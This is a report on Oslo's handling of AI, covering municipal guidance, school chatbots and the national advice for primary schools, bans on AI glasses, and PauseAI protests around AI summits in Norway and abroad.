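Child welfare records are full of personal data, so the municipality is no longer waiting to use AI with such data in these services. This doesn't necessarily break the guide, which allows specific rules for services the municipality has adopted, but the 2023 advice is now a poor description of what employees do. Mistakes also matter more here than in the caseworker's letter. If the software attributes a remark to the wrong parent and the employee misses it, the error may end up in the file that others later rely on.

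The municipality keeps its list of AI services on an internal SharePoint site, where residents can't easily look it up. The guide also doesn't require agencies to report whether they have adopted its rules. It is unclear whether the guide still applied in December 2026 and how closely employees follow it.

### A chatbot for every school

Because Oslo is both a municipality and a county, the Education Agency runs public schools for all ages. In March 2024 one of its directors, Trond Ingebretsen, presented its plans to the city's parents' committee. Ingebretsen (2024), in *Teknologi på en klok måte*, counts 92,000 pupils and 17,500 employees, and lists four main goals for AI:

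- Employees should be able to try AI in ways that protect privacy.
- The agency should find out, together with teachers, pupils and parents, whether AI can make teaching more varied and assessment fair.
- All pupils should have equal access to explore AI.
- All pupils should be able to judge content critically, whether a person or a machine made it.

Pupils and teachers reached the schools' own chatbot at ki.osloskolen.no. According to Best of AI, a site that summarises news, the municipality provided GPT-3.5 Turbo for 110,000 pupils and employees and did not allow their use of it to train new models. Anne Kristin Furuset of the Union of Education objected that pupils who paid for GPT-4 would have a better model. Both models are long outdated, but her objection applies whenever some families can afford a better model than the school provides.

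Equal access came with limits. Ingebretsen also described web filters, central control of tablets and PCs, and internet access that the teacher can restrict, because pupils still have to learn to write for themselves. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the agency had to get devices to every pupil as fast as possible and build competence along the way. Web filters and better device management did not come until 2024.

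Privacy checks had also fallen behind. In January 2023 the education agency, Utdanningsetaten, published *Overordnet vurdering av personvern i digitale læremidler i Osloskolen*, a common starting point for assessing the privacy risks of digital learning tools. The city auditor, Kommunerevisjonen, examined two schools that year, Hauketo and Nordseter. Its *Personvern i skoler* (2023) concluded that the handling of pupils' data was unsatisfactory despite some protective measures, partly because the agency had not finished assessing technology already in use. A chatbot needs the same kind of assessment, though the audit wasn't about AI.

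In its national advice from February 2024, the Norwegian Directorate for Education and Training (Udir) recommended tools that the school owner, here the municipality, had approved and checked for privacy. According to Udir, the school owner should normally buy access to a language model, and the legal basis for processing personal data is the school's public task under GDPR and the education rules, not consent. The age limit of 13 for children's own consent to online services therefore doesn't determine who can use a school chatbot. Under Udir's *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*, from June 2024, school owners had to decide whether to offer one to the youngest pupils.

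The Education Agency's own written AI rules have not been found, so it is unclear what age limits, if any, the agency set and what it decided about homework and exams.

### In the classroom

In a March 2024 presentation, *KI og hensiktsmessig bruk*, the teacher Dvergastein (2024) explains that teachers could make chatbots for a subject or task and share them with a class, but pupils couldn't make or share their own. One chatbot played Napoleon. Another used the Socratic method. The pupil made a claim, such as that justice is necessary in a society, and the bot questioned it one sentence at a time. A third played a member of the Storting who wanted to ban mobile phones in schools. It was supposed to argue politely in language a teenager could follow and then sum up both sides. Dvergastein said this one still didn't work very well.

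These bots support learning by making the pupil do some of the thinking. Dvergastein wanted pupils to understand the difference between using AI this way and using it to replace learning. In his experience, pupils used ChatGPT like Google and tended to accept what it wrote. He suggested requiring AI in some assignments and having pupils hand in every prompt and answer and reflect on how they had used it. He also said that lessons should not always include AI.

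Assessment was the harder problem. Dvergastein thought that a four-page text was, for the time being, no longer a good way to measure a pupil's competence in Norwegian. He wanted teachers to talk with pupils during the work and make assessment part of the teaching. This gives better evidence of what a pupil understands, but holding 30 conversations takes a teacher much longer than collecting 30 essays. Requiring pupils to submit their prompts doesn't solve the problem either, since they can leave some out.

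More than a year later, practice still varied. Pupils at Elvebakken, an upper secondary school in Oslo, said some teachers encouraged AI while others strongly opposed it, according to MojaNorwegia's *AI is entering schools faster than regulations* (2025). The pupils wanted clear rules, which is reasonable because the same use of a chatbot could count as good work in one class and cheating in another.

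### National advice to keep AI out of primary school

In May 2026 the Storting voted unanimously to ask the government for clear AI guidelines adapted to pupils' ages. On 19 June the government told Udir to issue national recommendations. According to Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen*, the government wants pupils in grades 1–7, roughly ages 6 to 12, to generally have no access to AI. Pupils in grades 8–10 can start using it gradually and carefully once their teachers know enough. Upper secondary pupils should learn to use AI in ways that prepare them for further study and work. Pupils who need AI-based tools for special reasons can keep them.

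Elster and Sørbø (2026) report in *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* that Støre argued uncritical use of AI can make pupils skip important steps in learning. His government also cited falling results in basic skills, although those can't show that AI caused the fall. AI use was common by then. In a national survey by ideas2evidence (2026), 65% of school leaders in primary schools and 89% in lower secondary schools said that their pupils used it.

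Teachers' organisations had wanted national action, but not all of them wanted this measure. In January, the leader of Lektorlaget, a teachers' union, had complained that the authorities had let things go too far. The leader of the Union of Education welcomed clearer guidelines but thought that removing access for every primary pupil seemed very intrusive. Education minister Kari Nessa Nordtun replied that children can learn about AI without using it, and that schools shouldn't repeat the mistake of uncritically giving digital devices to the youngest. Ingebretsen's account of 2020 partly supports her point, though the pandemic had left Oslo little choice.

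The measure reported in South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026) consists of recommendations, though the headline makes it sound like a law. They don't bind Oslo, but if the city followed them, it would have to narrow its goal of AI access for all pupils. A curriculum change does bind Oslo's schools from 1 August 2026. Under Udir's *Læreplanendring om varsom bruk av digitale enheter på 1.-4. trinn* (2026), they must be particularly cautious with digital devices in grades 1–4 and not let them dominate teaching. This rule covers the use of chatbots on tablets but doesn't prohibit it.

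### The ban on AI glasses

Oslo has been much stricter about glasses that can film and process what the wearer sees. In August 2026 Nordtun asked municipalities and schools to ban them in their codes of conduct, according to Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026). Oslo banned them in September for all grades and the whole school day. Julie Remen Midtgarden, the city government's member for education, still thought the national government was too slow. In Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-briller blir forbudt i Oslo-skolen*, she argues that a local code of conduct is not enough and that the state must regulate the glasses outside school.

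Later that month, her department wrote to the city districts to ban staff in municipal kindergartens from using the glasses. Midtgarden said there was no good reason to record children secretly, according to Digi.no's *Forbyr smartbriller i kommunale barnehager i Oslo* (2026). Unlike the 2023 guide, these bans apply without each agency having to adopt them. They are hard to enforce, however, because someone has to notice the glasses first, and Midtgarden herself complains that their design hides the filming.

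## PauseAI protests in Oslo

The municipality's rules don't limit how powerful an AI system may become. PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, wants governments to set such a limit. According to *Next International Protest*, PauseAI's announcement of its February 2025 protests, the group's volunteers want companies to stop training systems more powerful than any existing one until people know how to build them safely and keep them under human control.

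PauseAI's proposed limit has changed. In May 2024 the group wanted to stop at the level of GPT-4, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). The best models are now far ahead of GPT-4, so returning to that level would take away tools people use every day. A pause at the level of the most advanced existing system avoids this, but it would also leave in place whatever companies have built by the day it begins.

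It is also unclear what would end a pause. Gordon (2024) reports in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that the protesters would let development continue if companies agreed to thorough safety evaluations first. That is a much easier condition to meet than knowing how to build the systems safely, because a model can pass every test its evaluators thought of and still be dangerous.

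### Why the protests coincide with summits

If one company or country pauses alone, others can overtake it, so a pause would need agreement across several countries, above all the United States and China. In June 2026, Anthropic, one of the companies whose work PauseAI wants to pause, wrote that a slowdown by the world's AI companies would probably be a good thing, but that a company acting alone would only let its rivals pull ahead, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause* (2026).

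International AI summits bring together ministers who could start negotiating such an agreement. PauseAI held protests before the summits at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and announced more for the Paris summit in February 2025. Its petition for the February 2026 summit in India was titled *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*.

Officials write much of a summit's final statement in advance, so protesters who gathered during the Paris summit had little time left to change it. A draft of the statement leaked the week before and contained very little on safety regulation, according to Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. The Oslo protesters had a further problem, because the minister they most needed to reach was in Paris.

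### What PauseAI announced for Norway, and what happened

PauseAI's first large round of protests, on 21 October 2023, did not include Norway. The organisers announced seven locations in six countries in *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, and Copenhagen was the only Nordic city. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another campaign group, later reported that the protests had taken place.

The next round of protests was on 13 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Gordon, writing for TIME, counts Norway among 13 countries with protests but doesn't name a Norwegian city. DailyAI counts 14 cities. If both numbers are right, only one country had protests in more than one city. That was probably the United States, because DailyAI mentions New York and an early version of PauseAI's announcement (2024) included San Francisco. Norway would then have had a single protest. Oslo is an obvious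 guess for its location, but PauseAI also had people willing to organise in other Norwegian cities the following year.

PauseAI listed protests in 18 places for 7–11 February 2025, around the Paris summit. Three were in Norway: Oslo, Kristiansand and Trondheim. No other country had more than one. PauseAI marked Zürich and Milan, but not Oslo, as awaiting details, so the Oslo organisers may already have chosen a time and place.

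No account of a PauseAI protest in Oslo by journalists or organisers has been found, so the venue, exact date, speakers and turnout are unknown. The list shows that somebody planned a protest in the city in February 2025, but does not confirm that anyone attended. It is also unclear whether PauseAI held or planned anything in Oslo in 2026.

The lack of press coverage is only weak evidence that the protest didn't happen. People hold over 700 demonstrations a year in the square in front of parliament alone, according to the Storting's *Demonstrations in Eidsvolls plass*. That is almost two a day, so a journalist in Oslo has little reason to cover a small one. There is no evidence that PauseAI used the square, but a journalist would have just as little reason to cover a dozen people with signs elsewhere in the city centre.

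Other protests in the February 2025 round suggest what an Oslo protest might have been like. The event page for PauseAI's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia* lists 13 attendees. In Copenhagen, the organiser promised printed signs for everyone who signed up and dinner at a nearby restaurant, paid for by PauseAI Danmark, and said there would probably be hot drinks, according to *2 PauseAI Copenhagen protest* (2025). One person with a free afternoon and some signs can organise an event like that. This may help explain why Norway had three places on the list, and it also means a single cancellation could have removed Oslo from it.

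The only person in Norway with a documented role in the campaign is Jan-Erik Vinje of Fredrikstad, a town about 90 kilometres south of Oslo. On 4 February 2025, Vinje thanked signatories of PauseAI's petition about the Paris summit and invited them to a protest the following week (*Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus*, 2025). The message, signed "PauseAI Team", went to signatories in general and doesn't mention Oslo, so it is not evidence that Vinje organised a protest there.

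### The February 2025 demands and Tung's trip to Paris

PauseAI asked the summit's organisers and government delegates to make safety the focus of the meeting. It wanted them to:

- work together on global treaties and regulations to reduce serious and existential risks from AI, and to rein in the companies racing to build more capable systems
- plan international bodies to enforce those treaties and regulations
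- share and review best practices on how each country can contribute

The Swedish organisers added in PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)* that the new bodies should have enough resources and authority to enforce the agreements.

These demands do not include a pause. A government could have agreed to all of them without asking any company to stop training a model, although PauseAI obviously hoped a treaty would lead to one. PauseAI's British campaigners called directly for an "AI Pause Treaty" that week, Westminster Extra reports.

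Karianne Tung, then Norway's minister of digitalisation, attended the summit. According to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* (2025), she said it was more important than ever for Norway to join international discussions of AI. She wanted Norway to use AI's opportunities while ensuring that its development respected democratic values and basic rights, and she promised to contribute to this in discussions of international regulation.

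Tung and PauseAI therefore agreed that international regulation mattered, but they had different dangers in mind. In her statement, Tung didn't mention existential risk, a treaty or an enforcement body. Her programme included a workshop on AI and children's development, another on women and technology, and a visit to Google about protecting children online. On the last day she went with a Norwegian business delegation to Mistral, a French company among the most ambitious AI developers, which PauseAI wanted governments to restrain. The University of Oslo's language researchers had adapted a Mistral model.

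A short press release can't cover everything Tung discussed in Paris. She also met the UN's envoy for digital technology, and they could well have talked about a treaty. Her meetings with ministers from Iceland and the Netherlands may have involved the kind of exchange between countries that PauseAI asked for. The Norwegian government was aware of the larger risks, as Støre's speech at the University of Oslo five months earlier had shown, but Tung's ministry did not say publicly that she went to Paris to raise them.

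PauseAI had good reason to complain about the summit. It ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that had 60 signatories, but the United States and Britain refused to sign, according to *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025). At the previous summit in Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says the Paris programme included no follow-up on those promises and calls the summit a setback for managing AI risks worldwide.

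### Is protesting a good idea?

PauseAI's case for protesting starts from the public's lack of attention to expert warnings about AI. Tara Steele, a freelance writer at the London protest in May 2024, told Gordon that the warnings weren't getting through to the general public. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, had both said that AI might lead to human extinction. Politicians can ignore an interview with a scientist more easily than voters who give up a Saturday to protest because of what the scientist said.

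Anthony Bailey, who also protested in London, accepted that AI could bring benefits but worried that the most profitable systems would also be the ones people could most easily lose control of. If he is right, companies will build those systems unless someone outside the industry stops them.

Yann LeCun, the third of the godfathers, disagrees. Gordon quotes his warning that people are exploiting fear of AI and risk scaring others away from a technology with many benefits. This is a reason to be careful about frightening people, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified. If the chance of extinction is tiny, PauseAI is doing harm by delaying useful medicine and science, but the higher the chance, the easier it is to justify a few years' delay. PauseAI's 2024 announcement cited average estimates of 9% to 40% for the chance that AI destroys humanity. Many AI researchers, probably including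 those Glad gathered, would reject those estimates.

In September 2026, Suvatne and Reisjå (2026) reported a different criticism in *Mener dommedagsprofetier gagner KI-selskapene*, that prophecies of doom benefit the AI companies. The criticism has some merit, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. But it applies better to executives who warn about AI while selling it than to people who want a ban on training the next model, since a pause would cost the companies a great deal of money.

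Protesters also disagree among themselves. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug and other groups. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they had come with different concerns, including safety, labour, art and democracy, but had all concluded that AI should slow down. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a first-time protester is less sure about combining different concerns. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone but are otherwise optimistic about AI. They take worries about deepfakes and job losses seriously, but think worries about water use are dumb.

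The disagreement matters because a broad coalition, such as the workers' coalition Sterri and Skjelbred hope for, can bring in more people but may settle for less. Steele's case is more encouraging for them, because she protested mainly over the danger from future systems, even though she had seen demand for freelance writing fall since ChatGPT appeared.

It is hard to tell whether any of these protests have changed government policy. In Norway, Støre's 2026 appeal for control of frontier AI followed a warning from a researcher at Anthropic, and nobody has reported that a protest influenced it.

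### Stockholm and Berlin

Turnout at protests outside Oslo has grown. Gordon counted about 20 people in London in May 2024. PauseAI (2026) claimed that more than 300 people joined the February 2026 march and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. On 22 November 2026, hundreds walked from the BBC to Downing Street, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

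The nearest large protest to Oslo was in Stockholm on 5 December 2026. Several hundred people gathered in the square Medborgarplatsen under the slogan "Control AI – before it's too late!", according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026). "Several hundred" is a rough figure, because the article is an AI-written summary that takes the number from the Swedish news site Omni, which cites other Swedish media. One of the organisers was 19 and expected AI to change working life beyond recognition. The Swedish group also encourages people to email members of parliament.

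Berlin is nearly four times the size of Stockholm but had a smaller protest. About 90 people came to the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, according to the organisers' count in PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). Poor organisation seems an unlikely reason for the low turnout, since the German group has 15 local groups, has been in touch with more than 100 parliamentary offices since January, and cites an appeal for an AI safety agreement signed by 153 professors. Its co-leader, Benjamin Schmidt, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), an article on why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets. When a new group in Prague held its first demonstration, Sedlák also described public interest there as small so far in *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy,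 výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*.

Oslo can't be ranked against these cities without a turnout figure. Comparing its February 2025 listing with a Stockholm march almost two years later would also be unfair, because the movement grew a lot in between. Stockholm was on the same 2025 list, and its listing didn't indicate that several hundred people would later march there.

The Berlin protesters also changed their target, from the EU to their own government. At a demonstration in Brussels that February, PauseAI (2026) had asked the EU to open treaty negotiations. In Berlin, the day before a digital summit held by the German government, protesters demanded that Germany start negotiating an AI treaty with EU members and partners such as Britain. PauseAI reminded Chancellor Friedrich Merz that he had signed the September appeal on frontier AI and told him to act on it. Norway has no vote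 in the EU, so Norwegian protesters would have to start with their own government. They could ask more of Støre, because he launched the appeal.
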